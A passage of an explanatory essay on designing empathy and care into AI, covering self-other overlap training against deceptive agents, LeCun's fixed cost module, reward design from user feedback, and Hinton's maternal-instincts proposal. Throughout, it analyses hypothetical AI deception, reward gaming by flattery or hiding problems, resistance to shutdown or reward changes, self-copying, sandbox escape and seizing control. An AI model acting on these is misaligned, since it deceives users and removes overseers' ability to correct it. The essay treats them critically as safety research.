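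The researchers also tried the method on two simple agents moving around a plane with two landmarks. A blue agent knows which landmark is the goal, and a red agent, which doesn't, follows the blue one. They first trained the blue agent with a reward for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. After further training with the same reward plus the overlap loss, the blue agent moved much like an agent that had never been rewarded for deception. To keep it competent, they added a term that penalised large changes in its movements.

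In this experiment, the "self" input is a scene in which the red agent is too far away to see, and the "other" input is the same scene with the red agent in view. Making the network's activity match on the two inputs teaches the blue agent to behave as if the red agent weren't there. An agent that ignores its follower can't set a trap for it, but it also wouldn't notice if the follower needed help. The same problem weakens the finding that average overlap distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones almost perfectly, because the honest agents had no reason to pay attention to the red agent.

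### How far the burglar prompts reach

Because the prompt gives the model a thief's goal, its lies may be closer to role-play than to deception of its own. They are also morally unusual, since an honest answer helps Bob rob the house. Lies in ordinary conversation are a separate problem. *Deception in Dialogue* found that language models behaved deceptively in about 26 per cent of their turns even when they had seemingly harmless goals. It also found that reinforcement learning over whole conversations reduced deception by 77.6 per cent compared with alternatives. Nobody has reported how overlap training performs on the same measure.

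Training that cures one kind of lie may not cure others. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which researchers got openly available models to lie in 12 settings and then trained them to report whether they had lied. The training worked on the kinds of lie it included but carried over poorly to the rest. The study tested detection, not prevention, but it suggests that different kinds of lie may have less in common inside a network than we would expect from calling them all lies.

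The word "you" may not refer to much inside a language model either. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favour whichever identity they are given. Researchers told Alibaba's Qwen either that it was Qwen or that it was Meta's Llama, and its preference depended on which name they gave it. The result held in all four additional models they tested, including Qwen. If a sentence in the prompt can so easily change what a model treats as itself, an overlap between "you" and "Bob" may not extend to whatever guides the model when it works as an assistant. Carauleanu and colleagues propose trying the method on the markers that separate the assistant's turns from the user's, which would come closer to targeting the model's role as an assistant. They would also like to test it on models that hide their intentions over long periods.

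### Would further learning undo it?

Millidge's theory is the best reason to think that overlap alone could produce kindness. Learned values carry over to new situations that resemble old ones. "I am eating chocolate" and "Ahmed is eating chocolate" share many of the same concepts, so some of the value of the first will carry over to the second, and a creature with entirely selfish drives will be a little pleased for Ahmed. Millidge expects this effect to be strongest towards those most like oneself, which fits people's tendency to feel more for insiders than outsiders, and more for mammals than insects. He suggests that engineers could shape an AI's internal representations so that it represents human experiences similarly to its own.

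In his reply, *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes argues that a learner can value its own experiences and other people's differently, even when they seem similar. He compares tofu and feta, which look alike and are both eaten with a fork. People who like tofu don't assume from this that they like feta, because adults taste each one and form separate opinions. Eating tofu and watching Ahmed eat it differ at least as much, since only eating it fills the learner's own stomach. A learner has to represent that difference to predict what will happen next, and its value estimates can then use it.

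Under the temporal-difference rule, this spillover could fade quickly. Suppose a child values her own chocolate at 10 and Ahmed's at 4. Each time he eats a bar, she expects a little pleasure and gets none. If each correction removes half of the error, her value for his chocolate falls to 2, then 1, and is about 0.1 after five bars. Byrnes grants that a baby who loves hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he doesn't think the effect would last five minutes. He also grants that the shared concepts stay shared. He believes that evolution built compassion partly out of them, but that this took extra mechanisms, such as the pause in learning in his proposed circuit.

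People keep some reactions that Byrnes's argument implies they should lose. Most adults still wince when they see a stranger punched in the stomach, although they themselves aren't hit. Byrnes answers that tensing one's stomach takes almost no effort, while failing to tense it before a real blow could be disastrous. One useful reaction is worth fifty false alarms, so the brain should unlearn this one very slowly. Millidge agrees that people become less empathetic with age and repeated exposure, but he thinks that before the spillover fades, the brain passes it to other circuits that turn it into reward. Their positions are therefore quite close, since both need something besides the overlap.

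One commenter thought that the environment might teach children to care about others. A young child is better off when the people around her are well, so learning would strengthen her concern for them. Byrnes replied that people drop habits when the reasons for them disappear. He was forbidden to drive throughout his childhood, but started without a second thought when he was old enough. The commenter answered that being nice remains beneficial in nearly every environment. That may be true among people of similar power, but it gives an AI a reason to be kind only while kindness benefits it.

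In response to the general worry about losing useful distinctions, Carauleanu and colleagues say they want to keep them. They changed only one layer's activity in the language models and used prompts about a particular kind of situation. In larger experiments, they expect to add a term that protects ability, as they did for the blue agent. This addresses the danger of a model too confused to be useful, but not Byrnes's point that a model able to tell itself from Bob can learn to treat Bob differently. If lying to Bob then earned it more reward, ordinary training would push it towards lying. Carauleanu's team hope that larger models' tendency towards consistency will spread the honesty to new situations, but consistency could equally lead a model to give up one trained exception to its usual behaviour.

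An experimenter could test this by training a model for overlap, stopping that training, and then rewarding the model for a task where deception helps. Neither group did so. The blue agent kept its good behaviour while deception was rewarded, but the overlap loss was counteracting that reward the whole time.

Zhao and colleagues' agent avoids the problem by design. It learns to link the sight of red with its own bad feeling only from its own experience, and that link stays fixed while it learns how to act. Rewards can change what it does about another agent's distress but can't train it to stop feeling that distress. This is much like Byrnes's pause in learning, so the spiking agent is a small example of what he says is needed, not a counterexample to his argument. The design works as long as the agent can't modify the fixed link.

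### What to do with a shared feeling

Even a permanent overlap would not determine how an agent responds to the feeling it shares. A commenter on Byrnes's essay described finding a winning move in a strategy game he had been slowly losing. He could imagine his opponent's dismay perfectly well, and chuckled at it. When he was beating someone who was trying hard but had no chance, he felt sorry for them instead. He did not feel what his opponent felt in either case, and he doubted that a more accurate picture of the opponent's mind would have made him feel it.

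Byrnes gives the example of Alice, who has stolen his kettle and burns her fingers on it. He would be pleased because it hurts her, and just as pleased if nobody ever saw it. In his proposed circuit, a friend-or-enemy setting determines whether someone's pain produces pity or pleasure, and Millidge suggests something similar.

*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* argues that people at first share even their enemies' feelings and then switch this empathy off. Millidge cites brain recordings consistent with this, in which Israeli and Palestinian teenagers' brains first responded to suffering on both sides, then moments later damped the response to the other side's suffering. He infers that the teenagers had learned to do this, since no gene could specify who the other side would be. An AI that shared people's feelings could presumably also learn to switch off its empathy for some of them.

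The spiking agent is incapable of cruelty only because its designers made its emotion neurons inhibit its dopamine neurons. If the emotion neurons excited the dopamine neurons instead, the same mirroring would reward the agent whenever another agent turned red.

Like Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, shared distress also gives an agent a reason to look away. The agent in the rescue task couldn't look away, and could end its bad feeling only by going to help B. An agent that could choose where to look might find it easier to turn away than to help. The snow-clearing results suggest it would then help less, since even fully empathic agents did less when they could hardly see the others. Another commenter observed that people lose nothing by ignoring the feelings of someone who has no power over them. People might have no power over a very capable AI.

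## LeCun's fixed cost module and similar designs

Zhao and colleagues' agent kept responding to distress because its later learning couldn't change the link between seeing red and its own bad feeling. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he proposed a general-purpose agent with a much larger fixed part. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) presents a vision rather than a finished system, and LeCun acknowledges that almost all of its ideas have appeared elsewhere. He wanted to show how they could fit together in a machine that learns as efficiently as an animal and acts on its own drives.

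### The parts of the design

A perception module summarizes the present situation from sensor readings. A world model, which learns mostly by watching, predicts how that situation would change if the agent acted. An actor proposes actions. A cost module measures the agent's discomfort, which LeCun calls energy. Energy works like reward with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to keep it low.

The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hardwired and can't learn. It holds the basic drives and produces a number for how bad a situation is right now. The trainable critic learns to predict the intrinsic costs that will follow later, so it corresponds to the learned value function. For a situation s, the total is

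C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's prediction. Each ICᵢ is one drive and uᵢ is its weight. The critic is a weighted sum of the same kind.

The design also has a short-term memory and a "configurator", which prepares the other modules for the task at hand and sets the weights of the drives.

### One decision

Suppose a robot is clearing the dinner table. It has picked up a carving knife, and a child is standing between it and the sink. LeCun's planning procedure would run roughly as follows:

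1. The perception module summarises the scene, and the cost module scores it.
2. The actor proposes a series of movements, such as walking straight to the sink.
3. The world model predicts the situation after each movement.
4. The cost module scores every predicted situation and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the movements to lower the total, and the robot repeats steps 2 to 5 until it finds a cheap plan. All the modules are differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a slight change in each movement would affect the total.
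6. The robot carries out the first movement, or the first few, and then looks again.
7. The memory stores the situations and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

With invented scores and every weight set to 1, the robot might compare these plans:

| Plan | Battery use | Knife near child | Critic's forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the sink | 2 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
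| Walk round the table | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Leave the knife on the table | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The robot walks around the table. The first two columns of scores come from hardwired drives, and the third comes from the critic, which predicts more discomfort if the robot leaves the job undone.

The drives affect the decision directly at step 4 because the intrinsic cost can score situations that exist only in the world model, so the robot doesn't have to hurt a child before the intrinsic cost can penalize doing so. Similarly, in Byrnes's account of the salt-deprived rats, a hardwired rule responds to salt that a rat only expects.

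The drives also affect the decision indirectly, by training the critic. In the simplest version, the critic retrieves a past situation from memory, along with the intrinsic cost that followed some time later. It then adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference between that cost and its own prediction. If it predicted 2 and the later cost was 6, the error is 16. The stored situations can be imagined ones, so the critic can learn from plans the robot never carried out.

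LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", but the weights on its drives aren't fixed. If the configurator cut the weight of the knife drive to 0.1, perhaps to help the robot concentrate on tidying, the direct route would score 3.9 and beat the route round the table, even though the drive itself hadn't changed. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a job into steps, so much of the robot's safety depends on a part he hasn't specified.

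Planning is also slow, and the agent has only one world model to plan with. LeCun would therefore train a quick policy to copy the results of planning, so that practised skills no longer require planning. This policy acts without first using the world model or the cost module. If the robot had practised carrying knives only in empty kitchens, the policy might respond badly to a child, and the knife drive would detect the problem only after the robot had moved.

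### From drives to guardrails

LeCun suggests drives equivalent to pain, triggered by things like excessive force on a joint, and hunger, triggered by things like a low battery. He also suggests curiosity, a drive to have visible effects on the world and, for robots with legs, a drive to stand up. Social drives would make the AI seek human company, enjoy praise, feel good when people nearby are happy and find their pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violating hard-coded rules of behaviour as a source of discomfort.

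LeCun compares the fixed intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes counts among the parts of the brain that learn. Their designs are otherwise similar. LeCun expects such machines to have emotions of a sort. The intrinsic cost would produce immediate ones, like pain, and the critic would produce anticipatory ones, like fear.

LeCun's later statements put more emphasis on safety. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", an approach he calls objective-driven AI. In August 2025, he called Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts a simplified version of his own approach. In his LinkedIn reply, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he wrote that designers should hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete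 the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. He likened these guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

LeCun would add many simpler rules. The Decoder reports two, not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

A guardrail could be another term in the sum, in which case a large enough benefit elsewhere would outweigh it. It could instead be a hard limit, so that the robot rejects any plan in which it predicts the knife will come within a metre of a person. No benefit can outweigh a hard limit, but it can leave the robot with no permitted plan in a crowded kitchen. Submission and empathy can also conflict, for example when someone orders the robot to frighten the child.

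### A precedent from the 1980s

Roboticists have built simple hardwired layers for decades. Rodney Brooks described one of the best-known designs in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). The bottom layer kept the robot from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object, so the robot backed off when anything came close. It also stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. The second layer made the robot wander by choosing a new heading about every ten seconds, and the third sent it towards distant places.

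All the layers ran at once. The bottom layer needed no information from the others, so the robot could keep avoiding obstacles if a higher layer failed. But the higher layers could replace signals in the lower ones. For example, the wandering layer combined its chosen heading with the push from nearby obstacles and substituted the result for the bottom layer's command. A safety designer would want the lower layers to take priority in at least some cases, so that a higher layer couldn't switch off the reflexes beneath it.

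Brooks's bottom layer worked without a learned model because sonar measures distance directly. LeCun's rule about the kitchen knife could work in much the same way, with detectors for blades and people. Empathy can't work this way because no sensor measures unhappiness directly.

### What the fixed module would have to recognise

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts most of LeCun's architecture and thinks it might lead to kind machines if someone worked out what to put in the intrinsic cost. But he argues that LeCun's few sentences on the subject point in the wrong direction.

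He starts with the selfish drives. A robot that dislikes hunger has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging, whether by charming its owners or by getting its own power supply. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to want control over its circumstances. Safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of agents with very different goals to find the same things useful, such as power, resources and survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stay alive because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

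Byrnes argues that removing those drives wouldn't solve the problem. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a wish to design a better solar cell can make power useful. He also considers the objection that people have these drives too, and are pleasant colleagues if others treat them well. He answers that people usually have kindness as well, while a sociopath whom others treat well may cooperate only as long as it benefits them.

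So the social drives have to do most of the work, and LeCun doesn't explain how to program them. Byrnes fills in the gap with a guess, which he offers to revise if LeCun had something else in mind. Programmers record video from the robot and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with humans?
- Are nearby humans feeling joy?
- Is the robot in the company of humans?
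- Is someone praising it?
- Is someone in pain?

A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting negatively. The programmers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

Byrnes thinks this network would give an excellent score to an outcome he also fears from Sympathy Reward, in which an AI keeps everyone on a heroin drip, because the drugged people would be in company, apparently joyful, praising the robot and free of pain. He sees no strong reason in the design to expect the robot not to do this, though he doesn't claim that it certainly would.

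Two technical problems would remain even if the questions were perfect. The frozen network learned from ordinary scenes, and its scores may be wrong for scenes unlike any that people rated. Byrnes imagines a robot that notices it enjoys films of happy people and begins making its own. While adjusting the settings, it finds a strange texture that the network scores higher than any real person's joy. It then plays a film of that texture on a loop, and has a reason to stop people from turning it off.

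Even if the fixed cost were accurate, the critic could still be wrong. It learned from past situations, but a capable agent will consider plans that would change the world in ways unlike anything in its past. If the critic mistakenly predicts very low discomfort for one of these plans, a thorough search is likely to find it. This is a form of goal misgeneralization, and keeping the intrinsic cost immutable doesn't prevent it. One commenter pointed out that the actor also might not learn to follow the critic's estimates, in which case the agent would pursue yet another goal.

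LeCun's method of planning may make it easier for the actor to find these errors. To fool an image classifier, researchers often calculate how each pixel affects its output and change the pixels accordingly. At step 5, the actor does a similar calculation with movements instead of pixels. It has less freedom than someone editing an image, because its plans must lead to situations that the world model predicts are reachable. But situations in which it makes films are reachable, and the world model can also be wrong.

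### A moving target

A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost wouldn't process raw video. In LeCun's plan, its input is the agent's own representation of the world, which might already include a concept of a happy person.

Byrnes agreed that this might help the frozen network generalise. He thought it could also make the ratings much harder to produce, because people would have to judge what the agent was thinking about. If the agent sees someone who is physically comfortable but in distress, the right score depends on which of those facts it is considering. The representation also keeps changing as the agent learns, while the module that reads it stays fixed, so a pattern that stands for a frightened child may later stand for something slightly different. Byrnes's own proposal addresses the same difficulty in human brains by placing a learned predictor between the concepts and the hardwired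 circuit.

Another participant suggested training separate networks to translate the agent's representations into readable text. They also thought Byrnes overstated the difference between fixed and changeable parts, since an "immutable" module is one that its engineers update very slowly. They argued that the world model could also learn slowly enough for the fixed cost, the translators and people's understanding of the machine to keep up with it. They suggested that its most abstract concepts might need to stay much the same for five years at a time. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) develops their changes to the design. H-JEPA is LeCun's name for his planned hierarchical world model.

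This would probably make the module's readings more reliable, but it would conflict with LeCun's aim of building an agent that learns new things quickly. A company whose AI could revise its basic concepts only twice a decade would also have trouble competing with one whose AI could do so overnight.

A third commenter proposed that the module could learn from large amounts of video to predict how a typical human would feel. Byrnes replied that a network trained to predict the next frame can't answer questions about feelings without further training on labelled examples, and that he had already assumed programmers would start with the best available pretrained network. Better pretraining would reduce mistakes about ordinary scenes, but programmers would still have to decide which feelings to reward, and the network would still be vulnerable to an agent searching for its errors.

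Byrnes's most detailed criticisms apply to a mechanism he reconstructed himself, so LeCun could answer some of them by specifying a different one. The concern about changing representations is harder to avoid, because it follows from combining a fixed cost with a learned model. Byrnes also rejects the argument that a vision paper can leave details for later. He argues that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and spent only a few sentences on whether it would care about people, everyone would want that question settled before the rest of the work went ahead.

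### LeCun's answers and his company

LeCun doesn't appear to have replied to the essay. He has written on Twitter that alignment will be manageable and less difficult than many claim, but that anything said before there is a design for human-level AI is "mere speculation". His paper offers such a design, so this is an odd defence of it.

LeCun answered the coffee argument in a public exchange with Russell on Facebook in 2019. He argued that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then switch it off. He added that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that competent ones would include a way to add new safeguards when they noticed bad behaviour.

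The first reply has the same weakness as Pihlakas's bounded goals, since the robot may still resist anyone who interferes before the coffee arrives. The last reply is more substantial, because it would let people repair a badly written drive. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper's requirement that the intrinsic cost not be open even to "external modifications". Forbidding outside changes would make the engineers' initial mistakes permanent, while allowing such changes would give an agent that expects one a reason to prevent it.

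LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put its funding at $1.03 billion and reported that preprints from researchers around him showed that current world models are still brittle. AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among the four aims of its systems. It says its world models will let agents plan "subject to safety guardrails", but it doesn't explain how the guardrails will work or mention empathy. A company vice-president, Michael Rabbat, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company is developing a world model but has shown no public test of the cost module that was supposed to make the agent safe.

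Since the Hugging Face attack, LeCun has talked more about containment than instincts. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable". He is right that better sandboxes would have stopped this attack, but nobody had asked the agents to carry it out. Engineers who followed his own 2022 paper would want to know why so few of the agents found the harm unpleasant enough to stop.

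In Seoul that October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with suitable safety standards, building AI was safer than building jet aircraft (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, without the sudden arrival of a machine that could rule people. Gradual progress would give engineers time to notice a robot that enjoys strange textures, but it would help less with one that behaves well until it is capable enough to get away with something worse.

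### Hawkins and the map without a traveller

Hawkins thinks it is dangerous to copy the older parts of the brain at all. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he compares the cortex's model of the world to a map, which a general can use to plan a massacre or a trader to find customers. He argues that fear, greed and the desire to survive come from the older parts, and that a machine without those parts wouldn't mind being switched off.

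Hawkins expects useful machines to need some motives as well as a cortex. He expects designers to choose those motives and to leave out the wish to survive or reproduce. LeCun and Zador, the biologist who now draws a lesson for AI safety from hunger, made a related argument in a 2019 article for *Scientific American*. They wrote that intelligence doesn't generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do".

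Byrnes's worry about instrumental convergence applies to whatever motives the designers choose. A machine with no survival instinct may still resist being switched off, because it must keep running to finish a task such as fetching coffee. Leaving out the old brain has the benefit of removing aggression and jealousy, but designers, like LeCun, must still decide what to put in its place.

### Silver and Sutton's rewards from the world

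David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, would base an agent's motives on measurements of its surroundings. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has learned most of what it can from human text and must now learn from the results of its own actions. Many measurements could serve as rewards, such as profits, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels.

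Users would influence how much each measurement counts toward the agent's reward. If someone asks an agent to improve their fitness, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked into a reward. The agent learns to raise that reward, while feedback from the user adjusts the network. Suppose the network initially gives most weight to steps, and the agent repeatedly urges the user to walk, until their knees hurt. When the user complains, the network gives less weight to steps and more to sleep, and the agent changes its advice.

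Silver and Sutton present this as a safety advantage. An agent told to maximise paperclips could detect people's concern, and the network could change the agent's reward long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that physical trials take time, which would slow the agent down. They acknowledge that none of this guarantees the agent's goals will match people's.

The two levels can fail differently. At the lower level, the agent might raise the step count by persuading the user to put the counter on a dog. If the user notices, the upper level can correct this, which a permanently fixed cost could not do. At the upper level, the agent could get good feedback by flattering the user, hiding the sore knees or making complaints hard to submit. Byrnes's argument about lying applies here, because the user can only penalise what they notice.

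His worry that correction can come too late also applies here. An agent that wants paperclips now would see a coming change to its reward as an obstacle, and it might copy itself elsewhere or take over the reward network before anyone expressed concern. LeCun's fixed cost would at least prevent the takeover, provided that the hardware kept the agent out.

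## Hinton's proposal of maternal instincts

LeCun offered his guardrails of submission and empathy in reply to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who shared the Turing Award with him. In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that companies should give AI "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton expects any smart agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, whatever its main goal is. Hinton doesn't think people can stay safe by dominating such an agent, so he looked for cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The only one he found was "a mother being controlled by her baby".

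He explained the comparison more fully that December to the publisher Hejuan Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said that a huge amount of evolution went into letting babies control their mothers. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she genuinely cares about it. He wants people to build an AI that "cares more about us than it does about itself". He doubts that off switches would work, because an AI more persuasive than people could talk whoever guards the switch out of using it. He argues that a much smarter AI will be able to take over if it wants to, so people have to make it not want to.

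"Control" is a strong word for a baby's influence over its mother. Its crying can get her to feed and comfort it, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and whom it meets. If the analogy held, people could strongly influence what the AI wanted but would have very little influence over what it did.

### How he restated it in 2026

Hinton kept returning to the idea. The Irish site TechCentral.ie mentions a Canadian radio segment in February 2026 and quotes his call for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", since people can fire an assistant but not their mother.

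At a summit in New York in late May, Hinton said that millions of years of fighting between bands of apes had made people loyal to their own group and nasty to others. He expects the race between companies to build the smartest AI to produce beings that aren't nice to people either (Lichtenberg, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, 1 June 2026). On the *Big Technology* podcast in June, he said that people could still choose what these beings value. "And almost no resources are going into how do you do that," he added (quoted in the essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*).

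*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview that Hinton gave *The Atlantic* in September, after briefing US senators. He imagined an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. He thought that greater intelligence might make people safer if the AI's main concern was their well-being, but said that today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal someone gives them. Concern for people's well-being matters because an AI could understand exactly what they meant and still not care.

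In October, he spoke at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, pairs his image of a tiger cub that may grow up to eat its owners with his image of a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he told *The Telegraph* there that people should make AIs "really care about us", and that otherwise "we're toast". In November, he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was still not nearly enough effort going into how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

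### How it might be done

Hinton has not described a reward function, an architecture or a training procedure that would produce maternal care. His most concrete suggestion is that companies choose their training data more carefully. They train language models on almost any text they can get, which he assumes includes the diaries of serial killers. He wouldn't teach a child to read from those, at least until the child had a strong moral sense. He told Zhao that more careful selection would make AI less dangerous but wouldn't solve the whole problem.

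In New York, Hinton said a company that cared about humanity's future would place "lots and lots of bets" on ways to develop better beings instead of building one huge computer. He also suggests that countries could each set up an institute to test such methods on their own best AI, then share whatever stopped it from wanting power without revealing what made it smart. He thinks governments would cooperate on this because none of them wants AI to take over.

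Better data might improve what a language model learns by imitation, but it would do less for an agent that learns by trial and error. A mother's care also doesn't come from what she has read. Yoshida and Man came closer to what Hinton describes by making their agents' reward depend on a partner's hunger, but a person's well-being is harder to measure than a simulated energy level.

Critics also dispute Hinton's premise that companies are making beings. *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (Fabbretti, 2026) reports that Hinton believes AI is already conscious, a view that much of the scientific community rejects. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the New York talk that language-model researchers are creating "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. Even if Marcus is right about consciousness, that would make little difference to the proposal.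 An agent that attacks a company's servers is dangerous whether or not it experiences anything, and engineers would still want a motive that stopped it. But his objection does count against expecting an AI to develop care as a child would, which is how Hinton sometimes talks about training.

### Parental care in the mouse brain

The maternal instincts Hinton appeals to have a biological basis, which researchers understand best in mice. Much of it depends on the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, where Catherine Dulac's laboratory also found the neurons for loneliness.

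Virgin male laboratory mice typically attack pups, while virgin females and parents of both sexes usually care for them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (2014), Zheng Wu, Anita Autry and colleagues in Dulac's laboratory looked for the cells responsible. They found that a group of neurons containing galanin, a signalling molecule, was active while mice cared for pups. Killing these neurons made both males and females much worse parents. Virgin females that lost more than half of these neurons stopped caring for pups and tended to attack them instead.

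The researchers then made the same neurons in virgin males sensitive to light and switched them on when a male approached a pup. The males attacked the pups less and began grooming them. They hadn't learned anything new about pups, so the change came from the state of the circuit, as it did when salt-deprived rats suddenly wanted salt.

In 2018, Johannes Kohl and colleagues at the same laboratory divided the galanin neurons according to where they send their signals. They reported that stimulating one pathway increased grooming. Stimulating a second made mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups, but the mice didn't interact with the pups more once they got there. Stimulating a third made mice less interested in other adults. Maternal instinct therefore consists of separate motives and actions, and an engineer who copied only one of them might build a machine that approached people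 but didn't help them.

Hormones prepare the circuit before the pups arrive. In 2023, Kohl's laboratory showed that two hormones of pregnancy, oestradiol and progesterone, act directly on the galanin neurons. Oestradiol makes them less active at rest but more excitable, and progesterone helps them form new connections. Mice whose galanin neurons lacked receptors for these hormones didn't develop the usual parental behaviour during pregnancy. Males also change, and stop killing pups about three weeks after mating, roughly when their own would be born.

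Cues from the young then set off the behaviour. Pups that have strayed from the nest make ultrasonic calls, and mothers fetch them. Smell can also suppress care. Wu and colleagues found that virgin males without a working pheromone sense tended pups instead of attacking them. These cues are simple enough for hardwired circuits to use, which also makes them easy to exploit. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, partly because the chick calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood. The robot that Byrnes imagines, which films strange textures, has the same weakness.

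The mouse experiments are good evidence that a small, mostly innate circuit can turn an attacker into a caregiver. As with loneliness, they are weaker evidence about whether the animal is concerned for the other's welfare. They also don't show such a circuit governing a mind that understands how the circuit works, which is the situation Hinton is considering.

### Care with conditions

Hinton told Zhao that mothers want the best for their children whatever the children's intelligence or abilities, and that a superintelligence should feel the same about people. Many animal mothers are more selective. Golden hamsters often eat some of their newborn pups, and when experimenters changed the size of litters, the mothers adjusted how many they ate. A hamster that can raise only six pups may leave more descendants by killing two of eight than by letting all eight starve.

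The brain contains circuits for harming the young as well as for caring for them. In *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice* (2023), Long Mei and colleagues identified a group of neurons near the hypothalamus that drives females to kill pups. These neurons and the neurons in the medial preoptic area that promote care inhibit each other, and motherhood shifts the balance towards care. Infanticide is also common outside the laboratory. A 2014 survey of 260 mammal species by Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard found reports of males killing infants in 119 of them.

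Even good mother rats eventually lose interest in their pups. Eight days after giving birth, rats in one experiment preferred a chamber they associated with pups to one they associated with cocaine. By day sixteen, they preferred the cocaine chamber. Fading care suits pups because they will soon feed themselves, but people would never catch up with a superintelligence, so they would need its care to last.

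Hinton could answer that he wants to borrow only the caring part, as Byrnes would leave out spite. Designers have no reason to include a circuit for infanticide or a schedule for weaning. But his argument that maternal care works relies on evolution having tested it, and evolution tested the whole system, including the conditions under which mothers stop providing care. A version without those conditions would be untested. It would also need a way to choose between people whose needs conflict, as a mother of eight does by favouring some children over others.

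### Adults in the place of infants

TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist because it relies on the idea that care is feminine and involves self-sacrifice, though the article accepts that Hinton may not intend it that way. Hinton has given grounds for this criticism by contrasting maternal care with what he calls a "classic male view of the world", in which the boss has to keep AI subservient. His argument would change little if it referred to fathers instead of mothers, and the galanin neurons also control care in male mice.

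Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton for another reason. She told CNN in August 2025 that he had framed the problem the wrong way, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves. Unlike babies, adults make their own plans, and a loving AI guardian with unlimited power could stop them from smoking, climbing mountains or giving money to a cause it thinks foolish.

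Hinton said something close to this in his *Atlantic* interview. He said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when it had to, but that if it was much smarter than people, "a lot of the time it just will take control away from us", because that would be how to get things done. So he doesn't expect benevolence to leave people in charge. He told Zhao that technology executives wouldn't like his model for this reason.

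Hinton defends the proposal by arguing that if people can't control a superintelligence, they are choosing between one that cares about them and one that doesn't, and most would rather be in the position of children than die. This argument is strong if developers can't avoid building such an agent, but Hinton also takes seriously the possibility that they can. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reports that he has become more optimistic partly because of work by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him and LeCun. Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions and gives advice but takes no actions.

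Some parents also raise children to make their own decisions. Designers could aim for that kind of care, in which the AI values people's choices as well as their comfort. But the design would then draw less on the bond with a helpless infant, which is the part of parental care that biologists understand best.

### Would the care last?

In 2025, Hinton responded to the worry that an AI might rewrite its own code to remove its maternal instinct. He said in Las Vegas that most of these caring AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct "because they don't want us to die". In December, he compared this to asking a mother whether she would like to stop being annoyed by babies crying. He said most mothers would refuse because they would realise that this would be bad for the baby.

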